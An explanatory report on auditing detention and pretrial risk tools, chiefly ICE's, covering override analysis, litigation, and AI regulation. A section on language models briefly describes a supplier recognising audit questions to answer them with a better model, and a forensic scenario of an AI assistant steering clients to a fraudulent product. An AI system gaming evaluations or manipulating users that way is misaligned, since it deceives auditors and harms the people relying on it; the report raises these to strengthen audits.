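Before the change, the detention rate is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.99, or 78.6%. Afterwards it is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.98, or 96.2%. To split the increase, the auditor combines the new settings with the old responses, which gives 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.99, or 97.1%. The new settings therefore account for a rise of 18.5 points, and the change in officials' responses accounts for a fall of 0.9 points.

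The agency could truthfully announce that its officials now override recommendations to detain twice as often, in 2% of cases instead of 1%. Meanwhile, the share of people who avoid detention has dropped from 21.4% to 3.8%.

The split depends slightly on whether the auditor changes the settings or the officials' response first. To start with the response, the auditor needs a figure for how often officials would now detain someone whom the tool recommended releasing, and no such cases exist. If that figure had stayed at 50%, the settings would account for 18.0 points and the response for −0.4.

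A change in who enters the system can also alter P(r). An auditor can separate this effect from that of the settings by replaying the old settings on the new year's cases. Suppose the old settings would have recommended release for 25% of those cases, referral for 30% and detention for 45%. With the old responses, the detention rate would have been about 81%. The change in cases would account for about 2.5 of the 18.5 points, and the settings for the other 16.

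The split is arithmetic and doesn't assign blame. It assumes officials would have detained 99% of the people newly recommended for detention, although many of these people were safer than those who used to get that recommendation. Officials who judged each case on its merits would have released more of them. The small figure for human response means officials did little to offset the new settings, and they still share responsibility for the detentions.

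In the New York figures, the tool almost never referred people with low scores on both scales before 2017, but in 2018 it referred 144 of 163. There is therefore no baseline for how people responded to referrals in this group, and nobody can calculate what would have happened under the new settings if they had responded as before.

Hausman's table also gives only separate totals for recommendations and decisions, so an auditor can work out only a range for how many recommendations of each kind led to a given decision. In 2018, all but five of the 163 people were detained without bond, so at least 139 of the 144 referrals must have ended that way. The range for 2016 is much wider. Of the 82 people the tool recommended releasing, supervisors detained between 35 and 66 without bond.

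Confusing the tool's recommendations with final decisions can lead to the wrong conclusion about the software. The Intercept reported that the tool recommended detention for 53% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 97% afterwards. Those figures appear to be final decisions, which Hausman puts at 53% and 96% for people with low scores on both scales. Before the change, the tool recommended release for 69% of that group, so it can't have recommended detention for 53%. Afterwards, it mostly referred them to supervisors, who chose to detain them.

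### Looking for a jump at the change date

An auditor can use a discontinuity test, as Hausman did in his 2025 study. The auditor plots the weekly release rate, fits one line to the weeks before the change and another to the weeks after, and measures the gap between the lines at the change date. This gap shows any sudden effect separately from a gradual trend, which affects the slope of the lines.

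Comparing simple averages from before and after a change can mislead an auditor. In New York, ICE released about 16% of people between January 2013 and 5 June 2017, and under 2% from then until September 2019. In a 2020 declaration, Hausman attributed the change in decisions to the change in the tool's recommendations. But his own yearly figures show that the release rate had already fallen to about 6% in 2015, so the long average greatly exaggerates the drop in June 2017. His later discontinuity test, on national data, is much better evidence and found a smaller drop.

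The test fails if something else happens on the same day. An auditor should look for orders, memos and staffing changes with that date, and check whether decisions also jumped for people whose recommendations stayed the same. If they did, the new settings can't be the whole explanation. The auditor can also run the test on dates when nothing changed. If similar-sized gaps appear on those dates, the gap at the real change date is only weak evidence that the new settings had an effect.

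A sudden change in the mix of cases can also produce a gap. New York's caseload nearly doubled in 2017, and the additional people may have differed from those ICE arrested before. The auditor should check whether the mix of ages, criminal records, dates of entry and similar facts changed abruptly. Risk levels are a poor check because ICE changed the scoring on the same day.

Timing can cause subtler errors. Officials who know that a change is coming may hurry some cases and delay others. A case may also receive its recommendation under the old version and its final decision under the new one. The auditor should sort cases by the date of assessment and repeat the test without the few days on either side of the change.

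A real jump in outcomes may not last. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studied a Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5% and bonds that required no money rose by 6.5%. Neither effect lasted more than two months, so an auditor who looked only at the jump at the change date would have reported a success and missed that it faded.

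Operators can make the test stronger by introducing changes one office at a time. ICE launched its tool this way, starting in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and reaching the rest of the country between November 2012 and January 2013. If a national order takes effect on the same day as new settings in one office, an auditor can look at the other offices to see what the order did by itself.

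### Reading the reasons for overrides

The auditor should sample each kind of override separately, because a general sample may contain very few of the rarer kind. In a sample of 200 reasons for overrides, an estimate that 30% cite local policy has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Two people should classify the reasons independently, without knowing which version of the tool was in use.

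The reasons officers give for overrides are most useful when the auditor compares them with what the tool leaves out. ICE acknowledged that its tool left out whether a person had entered the country as a minor, how long they had lived there lawfully, whether they qualified for relief from removal, and conditions in their home country. In one training scenario, an officer disagreed with continued detention because conditions in a man's home country had changed and ICE probably could not remove him. The supervisor released him. Many overrides for reasons like these would suggest that the tool omits something it should consider, while many that cited an office's refusal to offer bond would suggest that the office was resisting the tool.

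Officials may also write down a reason that isn't the real one. If 40 overrides cite the lack of a fixed address, but officials accepted the recommendation in 400 similar cases with no fixed address, something else probably influenced the 40. The auditor should read some of these accepted cases too. Referrals need no written reason, so the auditor should also interview supervisors about some of them.

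### What changes with a language model

Unlike a points-based tool, a language model may give different answers to the same facts, and the company that hosts it may change it without telling the agency that uses it. For every case, the operator therefore needs to keep the full prompt, any documents the software added to it, the model version, the generation settings and the original output.

A version name may not be enough to identify the model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a model's weights, hidden instructions, safety filters and hardware can change while its public name stays the same. They analysed 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, using a code that OpenAI supplies to identify the configuration that produced each answer. None of the names was stable enough for an audit to rely on,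 not even those that included a fixed date. An agency that runs its own copy of a model can avoid this problem by keeping the files.

Outsiders can detect some of these changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the test looks for a shift in the averages. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 or more for two other methods. They monitored 189 hosted models for over four months and found, for example, nine likely changes among 14 models hosted by the company Fireworks.

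Only some services reveal these probabilities, including 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models. An auditor also can't use the test to determine whether a change affected any recommendations. To find that out, the auditor must replay the cases, running each one repeatedly.

Suppose a model recommends detention for a borderline case in 60% of runs. Two runs of the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time, so an auditor who runs the old and new prompts once each could easily mistake chance variation for the effect of the new prompt. If the old prompt produces "detain" in 12 of 20 runs and the new one in 17 of 20, the difference could still be due to chance. If the counts are 60 and 85 out of 100, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

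Borderline cases need the most repeat runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that technical variation between runs had a significant effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly any on those near 0 or 1. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls how much randomness is deliberately added, to zero helps but doesn't guarantee identical answers, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). The guidelines recommend archiving the original outputs. The variation also matters for the person whose case it is, because the official saw only one of the possible answers.

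### Access, and the objections to it

These records may be split among several parties. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts and logs but not the model's weights, the model's supplier has the weights, and an outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs. They found no standard procedure for making a supplier disclose more. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly concludes that nobody has a complete view of a complex AI system.

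*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside auditors get access to leading AI systems at the developer's discretion, and often can only ask questions and read the answers. But for most purposes, an audit of settings does not need the model's weights, because the agency itself should hold the prompts, thresholds, recommendation tables and decision records.

Agencies may object that sharing these records would violate people's privacy. This objection doesn't apply to replaying invented cases, which contain no personal data. For other steps, Zaccour and colleagues tested several privacy protections by simulating audits on data about people on parole in Georgia and health coverage in New York. Adding random noise to group totals protected individuals and seldom misled the auditor, except when samples were small or the noise was extreme. Synthetic data, which software generates to resemble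 real records, consistently hid differences between groups.

Small samples could also mislead auditors. In one test, the model disadvantaged Black parolees by 7 percentage points, but more than one in ten samples of 1,000 people made it appear to disadvantage white parolees. Removing a single important fact from the records could also hide a disparity. An agency that shares too little can appear cooperative while making its tool look fairer than it is. Zaccour and colleagues recommend noisy totals for public release and secure access to individual records for auditors.

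Agencies also argue that people could game a tool if they knew its rules. This is a reasonable concern for fraud detection, where a claimant might learn which answers avoid scrutiny. The concern is weaker for detention, because nobody can change an old conviction. A person who finds a lawyer or a stable address because of the rules may also become more likely to appear in court. In either case, the agency can show the rules to an auditor without publishing them.

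Suppliers can also game an audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest supplier could recognise test questions and answer them with a better model than its customers get. To make this harder, an auditor should keep the fixed cases secret, vary their wording and mix them with ordinary traffic.

Trade secrecy is a weaker argument against disclosure when the agency wrote the rules itself, as ICE did. Where a company's secrets are involved, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the company publish a signed reference to each log entry, with a version number and a code computed from the file. Outsiders can then confirm that the file existed on a given date and has not changed since, but only an authorised auditor can read its contents.

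If the operator refuses all of this, an auditor can still detect unequal treatment from outcomes alone. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a tax authority algorithm that looked for childcare benefit fraud. Zaccour and colleagues report that the Institute had only group totals of correct and incorrect predictions, but that its analysis was used as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. An auditor can also detect a sudden rise in detention from final decisions, but can't tell from them whether the software or the officials caused it, or how the detained people would have behaved if released.

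An auditor who also has the tool's recommendations can learn much more, even without the rules. From New York's records, Hausman dated the tool's last bond recommendation to 13 February 2015 and its last release recommendation to 5 June 2017. The first date fits ICE's internal email about the new scoring, sent two days earlier. He also found three later release recommendations, all from one day in September 2019. They were for people with a high flight risk who were then detained, and he concluded that they were data errors. This method works well when a recommendation disappears completely. If ICE had only moved a threshold, he would have seen more people in one risk level and fewer in another, which a change in arrests could also explain.

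## Who has uncovered hidden changes, and how long did it take?

Users noticed changes to Grok's prompts from its public answers, but outsiders took one to six years to learn the details of each major change to ICE's tool.

| Change | Took effect | On the public record by | Delay | Disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New points, thresholds and recommendation table | January 2014 | 2020 | Over 6 years | Evans and Koulish |
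| End of bond recommendations | February 2015 | February 2020 | 5 years | NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders |
| End of release recommendations | June 2017 | June 2018 | 1 year | Reuters |
| Higher flight-risk ratings for long-term residents | Mid-2017 | December 2020 | About 3½ years | NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders |

### The press report of June 2018

Reuters published its article on 20 June 2018, 380 days after the tool's last genuine release recommendation in New York. ICE confirmed the change. The Department of Homeland Security told the news site Quartz in a statement that it had removed the recommendation in order to "better align" ICE's processes with a presidential order on immigration enforcement (Defense One, 2018).

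The official account was also unreliable about bond. Vice quoted a statement that the tool "can still make recommendations on bond eligibility", but ICE had ended those recommendations in February 2015. Anyone who trusted the statement would have thought that low-risk people could still get a bond recommendation.

The press uncovered hidden changes fastest, and its reporting led others to look further. Within six weeks, Griffith (2018) had asked ICE for the tool's contracts in *Contracts related to development of the Risk Classification Assessment instrument*, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had asked about the tool's changes and results, and Singer-Vine (2018), of BuzzFeed News, had asked for documents ICE produced while making the 2017 change. Despite the publicity, the tool still lacked its release recommendation in March 2022, under a different president.

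### The researchers' requests

Koulish and a colleague, Mark Noferi, began asking for records when ICE was piloting the tool. Between September 2013 and June 2014, ICE gave them 505 case summaries from its Baltimore office without a lawsuit. The summaries listed risk levels and recommendations but not the rules that produced them.

In autumn 2014 they joined Evans and two others in filing five more requests. Three asked for the rules on mandatory detention, risk and vulnerability, and two asked for results. In November the department replied that it had "no records responsive" to the requests about mandatory detention and risk. By then it had used the tool nationwide for almost two years and had described it to Congress. It waived its fees for one of the five requests and refused to for the other four, although the researchers had made the same argument each time.

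Evans and Koulish report that the group appealed by naming documents it already knew about, with dates, and listing ICE offices that the department had not searched. Someone who had only heard that the tool existed could not have done this. The appeals took nearly a year and produced little more than a redacted spreadsheet.

In February 2016 the group sued in federal court in Minnesota, represented for free by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. The department then handed over documents much faster. The two sides signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump took office, because the researchers wanted to avoid renegotiating it with new officials. Their lawyers still had to challenge the department's compliance several times. The researchers did not learn how the tool calculated risk, or how ICE had changed the calculation, until the last data arrived in May 2018.

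None of the documents contained validation evidence, although the researchers had asked for it. This strongly suggests that ICE never validated the tool, since an agency accused of inventing its risk scores would have had good reason to produce a favourable study. It isn't proof, because the department did not certify that its search for validation evidence was complete, as it did for guidance on overrides, the entry of crimes that require detention, and communication with detention facilities about vulnerable people.

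The 2014 records requests produced by far the fullest account of the settings, including summary results for 1.4 million assessments and detailed results for 2,500. The final data arrived more than three and a half years later, and the researchers published their full analysis two years after that. Their reconstruction of the rules stops in October 2016, even though ICE removed the release recommendation almost a year before it finished handing over the records.

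### From a records suit to an injunction

NYCLU heard almost nothing from ICE for months after its July 2018 request, so it sued that December. The lawsuit produced the New York records that Hausman analysed. In February 2020 NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders used them to bring a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*, accusing the New York office of an unannounced "No-Release Policy".

In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, an opinion in the same case, Judge Hellerstein relied on Hausman's figures. Among people rated low risk on both scales, the share whom ICE released or offered a bond had fallen from 47% to less than 4% after 5 June 2017.

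ICE denied having such a policy. A deputy director of the New York office said that officers considered each case, and that 2,108 of the 2,477 people they arrested in fiscal year 2019 had a criminal conviction or a pending charge. He also cited a national rise in missed hearings among people ICE had released. These facts might explain a lower release rate overall, but they don't explain well why releases fell so sharply among people ICE's own tool rated low risk. The tool had become stricter about flight risk in 2017, so people who still got a low rating should, if anything, have been safer than those who got one before.

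The case was about how ICE decided whether to detain people, and individual consideration could still lead to detention. One of the two named plaintiffs, Jose Velesaca, had two convictions for drunk driving, and an immigration judge refused him bond a few days after the suit began. The other, Abraham Uzategui, had overstayed a visitor's visa and faced a charge of petty larceny. He lived with his wife and daughters, and was still waiting for a bond hearing when Hellerstein heard the case.

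The judge ruled for the plaintiffs on 31 March 2020, 32 days after they sued. He moved quickly because COVID-19 endangered people in detention. His May opinion relied on two principles that are useful for challenging unannounced changes. An agency may change its policy but must give a reasoned explanation, and a court can infer from an agency's conduct that it has adopted a policy, even if the agency denies it. At this early stage, the plaintiffs only had to show that they were clearly likely to prove the policy existed, and the detention figures were enough without a memo ordering officers to detain everyone.

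Hellerstein ordered the New York office to return to the individual assessments it had made before June 2017. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, he later gave ICE until 5 June 2020 to finish deciding or reconsidering the cases of people already in detention. The government appealed, then withdrew the appeal in October.

### What changed after the order

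An acting assistant director of the New York office testified later that year that ICE had not changed any substantive policy or practice to comply with court orders, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The office was still using the 2017 version of the tool. In December, the lawyers asked the court to make ICE go back to the earlier version.

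They did not get this in the settlement that ended the case in March 2022. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) dismissed the suit but let the court enforce the terms for three years. ICE admitted no wrongdoing and paid $75,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs. It promised to consider each person individually within 48 hours of arrest, except in emergencies, and to record the main reasons on a worksheet.

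The settlement did not require ICE to change the tool, and expressly allowed ICE to keep modifying it. But ICE had to tell its New York officers that the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and that they could always release someone or set a bond, whatever it recommended. So an officer deciding on someone like the driver from the first section would have had a written reminder that release was possible, but the tool still could not have recommended it.

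Every quarter, ICE also had to send the plaintiffs' lawyers each person's risk scores and recommendation, whether the officer and supervisor agreed, and the final decision. These records include most of what an auditor would need to measure overrides, but not the version of the tool. ICE had to give notice only when it removed a field from the data, so it could have changed a threshold without telling anyone.

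The data did show whether decisions had changed. Newsday reports the figures that Hellerstein compared when the lawyers returned to court in 2025.

| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | About 16% | About 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The first row does not show an earlier fall. By 2016 the office was already releasing or offering a bond to fewer than 6% of people, and the settlement failed to restore even that rate. The lawyers told the court that between January 2024 and February 2025 the office had released one person and offered no bonds, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025). Most of that period fell under the Biden administration, so the practice had continued after the president who introduced it left office.

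On 7 August 2025 Hellerstein found that ICE was violating the settlement. He ordered it to agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply (The Bronx Defenders, *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*). Anne Venhuizen, one of the lawyers, told City Limits, "What compliance looks like isn't clear." A court can order an officer to consider releasing someone, but an officer who has already decided to detain everyone can fill in the worksheet without considering release.

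The settlement also covers only people whom the law allows ICE to release on bond. In July 2025 ICE declared that people who entered without inspection were not eligible. The federal appeals court for New York later rejected that position in the case of Ricardo Barbosa da Cunha, a homeowner and business owner who had lived in the country for more than 20 years. NYCLU reports that once he got a bond hearing, an immigration judge found him neither dangerous nor likely to flee and ordered his release. The Supreme Court's coming decision on the policy could determine how many people in New York the settlement still protects.

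The lawsuits exposed the New York policy and gave two outside organisations regular data. Seven years after NYCLU's first request, the lawsuits had not raised the release rate. Some individuals may have benefited from the reviews that Hellerstein ordered in 2020, but the later figures show no lasting effect on the office.

### What the inspector general found

An inspector general can examine an agency's records without suing for them. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed the tool as part of a study of alternatives to detention, such as electronic monitoring. In the revised report, dated 4 February 2015, the inspector general judged the tool ineffective for deciding whom to release. This public criticism from inside the department came more than three years before Evans and Koulish received the full rules.

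ICE ended bond recommendations within days of the inspector's report, but this did not address the criticism. The report probably did not cause the change, which followed President Obama's new enforcement priorities, and was published too early to describe it. An inspection covers the version in use at the time, so its findings can be out of date almost as soon as they appear.

When the inspector general reported on the tool again in June 2024, a third of the people ICE detained had no assessment. Inspection had cost outsiders nothing and produced findings that ICE could not easily dismiss as partisan, but it had not made ICE fix the tool.

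### What open courts reveal and miss

Outsiders can start investigating more easily in criminal courts. Researchers could obtain the recommendation tables for New Jersey and Dane County, and Esthappan and Torres's team could watch judges at work. Dane County also allowed a randomised trial of the tool's advice, which would not have been possible through a records request. The county later changed its table, but it is unclear whether the research was the reason.

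In Dane County, the lawyers on both sides get the printout. The Intercept reports that people ICE arrested instead received a basic form saying that the agency had decided to detain them, without their risk levels or the tool's recommendation. They had no lawyer at that stage and could not submit evidence.

Chugh (2022), in *Risk Assessment Tools*, compares ICE's tool with the PSA and proposes that immigration judges, rather than ICE officials, make the first decision on release, with help from a reformed and independent tool. The agency that detains people would then no longer control the settings. If judges also had to disclose the score at a hearing, a missing recommendation would be much harder to hide.

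People watching an open hearing learn little about what happened before it. Riley learned through interviews that pretrial officers in Virginia adjusted the tool's inputs, which nobody watching in the courtroom could have seen. Pruss had to ask Pennsylvania judges to learn that most of them ignored the sentencing tool. Publishing a table doesn't show whether anyone uses it. Bechtel and colleagues had to compare a county's table with thousands of case records to find that pretrial officers were departing from it.

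### Access to ICE's records in 2026

In autumn 2026 ICE stopped disclosing where it was holding thousands of people with final deportation orders, Mann (2026) reports in *ICE Detains People in Secret. We're Suing to Make It Public*. The Marshall Project, the nonprofit news organisation where Mann works, sued ICE and the border agency on 20 October for the names, ages and locations of everyone in ICE's detention database. It believes this is the first suit for the full database since President Trump returned to office.

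Even if the Marshall Project wins, those records won't include the tool's scores or recommendations. The New York reports include both, but they go only to the plaintiffs' lawyers, under a court order that restricts their use. The public learned the release rate for 2022 to 2025 because the lawyers went back to court.

Academic researchers can still use the archive that Evans and Koulish published, and Hausman's 2025 study shows how much they can learn from national decision data. But the archive's rules are now ten years old. Anyone who wants the current rules would have to ask ICE again, although they could now request the rulebook, scoring spreadsheet and training manuals by name.

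## What do laws require of operators?

Outsiders learned of ICE's changes from a press report, records requests and lawsuits. A law could spare them that work by requiring operators to record each change of settings, log and explain overrides, and let people outside the agency see both records. None of the main legal regimes clearly requires all three.

| Regime | Changes of settings | Overrides | What outsiders can see |
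|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs, and a new assessment if the change is "substantial" | Must be possible, with no express duty to log or explain them | A public register, except for policing and migration |
| EU and UK data protection law | No duty specific to settings | No duty specific to overrides | An explanation of one's own case, if no human was meaningfully involved |
| Canada's directive | Updated assessment when functions or scope change | A questionnaire asks whether the agency logs them | Published assessment results |
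| US federal guidance | Monitoring that can detect changes | Human oversight, with no general duty to log overrides | A list of AI uses |
| New Jersey bail law | No duty specific to settings | Judges explain release orders that depart from the recommendation | The reasons in the order |
| California pretrial law | Agencies publish points and weights | No duty specific to overrides | Points, weights and validation studies |
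| Idaho pretrial law | Policies on the tool's use are open to inspection | No duty specific to overrides | The policies and, for defendants, their own calculation |

### The EU AI Act and its delayed start

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that authorities use to assess people in policing, migration and the courts. In the Act, "provider" means the developer and "deployer" means the operator.

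Most of those rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for these uses to 2 December 2027. The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

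The Act will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the new date, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, lists 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems in general, but the amended article sets it for systems that predate the rules. An agency that keeps an old model and only lowers its threshold could argue that the design is unchanged and so stay outside the Act until 2030.

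Once the rules apply, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, which reproduces the relevant article, the records must help identify situations that could lead to a "substantial modification". A threshold change might qualify, but the article does not require the records to show who made the change or why, as a settings log would.

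*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires the operator to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would have been too short for ICE's critics, because Reuters reported the end of release recommendations a year after it happened. By then, an operator that kept logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted the log entry for the change.

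### When a new threshold needs a new assessment

A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the EU AI Act's requirements before putting it on the market or into use. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An operator that makes such a modification takes over the provider's legal duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

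It is unsettled whether this covers thresholds. Schnurr, whose paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, imagines a retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. If the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings screen, the risks may change even though the code and training data do not. Schnurr wants the European Commission's planned guidelines to clarify such cases.

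The provider can influence the answer in advance. If its first assessment allows any cut-off between 50 and 80, an operator that moves from 80 to 50 has made a change the provider foresaw. This could be sound if the provider tested the whole range, but it could also let the operator change who gets shortlisted without further review.

Schnurr's hospital example shows how a setting's effect can change even when nobody changes the setting. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan declared in advance. The same score now describes a different group of patients, so the ward alarm may perform worse. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, but the two together carry a different risk.

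An agency that wrote its own tool, as ICE did, would already be the provider. For migration uses, the Act lets providers carry out the assessment themselves. The agency would therefore decide whether its own change was substantial and, if so, whether the new version complied.

### Overrides under the Act

*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The article does not require anyone to log an override or give a reason for it. An operator could meet the article's requirements even if its staff never used their ability to override the system.

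*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the awareness rule puts the duty mainly on providers, although automation bias also depends on the tool's design and the setting in which people use it. For example, a warning about automation bias would not have given ICE's supervisors more time or protected them from superiors who wanted more detention.

Operators have a separate duty to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Early preparations suggest that some will treat this as paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer, the decisions that person can make and the events that should prompt them to intervene. The law firm DLA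 Piper goes further and advises operators to record overrides and analyse patterns of disagreement. This is good advice, but the oversight article does not require it.

### What people outside the agency can see

Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. Registrations for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. Providers of those systems also don't have to submit their instructions for use, according to the Commission's text of the registration annex. Journalists and researchers would therefore have the least access to information about tools like ICE's, where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

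The exception covers whole areas of government. It applies to border-screening systems, where a public description could help smugglers avoid them, but also to detention tools, which are much harder to manipulate.

Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request documents through the authority that supervises the market. Someone harmed by a decision that relied on a high-risk system can ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out this right, which national or EU law can restrict.

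Suppose the driver from the first section were detained in an EU country with such a tool. He could learn that the tool rated him a medium risk because of two traffic offences. But he would not have to be told that the same facts would have led to a release recommendation a month earlier. An AlgoSoc article also argues that the right to an explanation may have limited practical effect because data protection law already provides a similar one.

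The Act is stricter when police search recorded images for a suspect's face. They must document each use in the police file and send annual reports to regulators, and they may not rely solely on a match to make a decision with adverse legal effects. The reports can combine several deployments and leave out sensitive operational data, so a change in the match threshold may not appear in them.

### When the score counts as the decision

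Data protection law already applies, whether or not a tool counts as AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". European regulators said years ago that an agency can't avoid this restriction just by having a person sign every decision, and Green quotes guidance that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

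In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

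The ruling makes override records legally important. For a person in detention, the relevant figure is how often officials reject advice to detain, not the overall override rate. If officials rarely reject it, the operator would need evidence that they examined each case before agreeing. The operator therefore has a reason to keep better records even if the law doesn't expressly require it to log overrides.

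A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the scoring company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see. The ruling helps a person check their own result, but it doesn't oblige the company to tell everyone else when it changes a threshold.

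The UK rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act allows more of these decisions than before, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. In the police face searches, officers compare the images before acting, so a force could argue that the rule doesn't apply. The arrest of Alvi Choudhury shows why the quality of that comparison matters more than whether it took place.

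### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions. Unlike many AI laws, it expressly includes systems built from fixed rules. Departments must complete an impact assessment, publish the results and update them when the system's functions or scope change. A new threshold doesn't obviously change the functions or scope, so a department might not treat it as a reason for an update.

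The assessment is a scored questionnaire. Some questions measure the system's possible harm, and others measure the department's precautions. The precaution questions cover whether an audit trail records the system's recommendations and changes to the system, whether people can override the system, and whether the department logs the overrides. These questions come closer to a settings log and an override log than anything in the EU's oversight article.

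But a department can answer no and still use the system, because its answers only affect the score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, the system's impact score is cut by 15%. Suppose a system scores 56% for impact, which puts it in the third of four levels, where a human must make the final decision. The reduction brings its score below 50% and moves it to the second level, where the directive allows decisions without direct human involvement. Promising to log human overrides could therefore help a department avoid the requirement that a human make the final decision.

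This is defensible if the logs and other precautions reduce the danger. But the questionnaire records only what the department says it will do. Someone would have to inspect the logs later to find out whether it did.

### US federal guidance and tools that don't count as AI

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, train the people who oversee them, monitor them for changes after deployment, and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

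Agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses, but these describe systems in general terms, so the public would not normally learn of a new threshold from them. The memorandum also excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. ICE's points, thresholds and recommendation table appear to fit that description, so the Department of Homeland Security may not have to list the detention tool in its AI inventory. A missing entry would not show that ICE had stopped using the tool.

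The EU Act has a similar gap. Its definition of AI, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The preamble excludes systems based solely on rules that people have defined. The PSA is harder to classify because researchers chose its factors and points by analysing data, but courts apply them as fixed rules. Most criminal justice tools are also simple statistical ones, so a law aimed at AI may miss some of those that officials have used longest.

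General law has so far constrained ICE more than AI guidance has. The judge in *Velesaca v. Decker* relied on agencies' ordinary duty to explain a change of policy. Even rules that plainly apply do not guarantee compliance. In 2024, for example, the inspector general found inadequate justifications.

### State rules for pretrial tools

Under New Jersey's bail law, a judge whose release order departs from the risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in the order. Defendants and appeal courts can then examine the judge's reasons. The requirement also means that whoever writes the recommendation table decides which release orders need the extra explanation. If the court system changed the recommendation for a charge from light to strict supervision, judges who kept ordering light supervision for that charge would have to start explaining why.

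For a time, the table had even more legal force. Koepke's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* describes a New Jersey court rule under which a recommendation against release could be enough to overcome the legal presumption of release. An official who added an offence to that part of the table could have weakened the presumption for everyone charged with it. The state's supreme court decided to revise the rule because it suggested that judges could detain someone based solely on the recommendation.

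The usefulness of a duty to give reasons also depends on the quality of the reasons. Esthappan heard judges make rulings "despite the" score. Such rulings might satisfy a duty to explain, but an auditor would struggle to tell from them whether the judge knew something the tool had missed.

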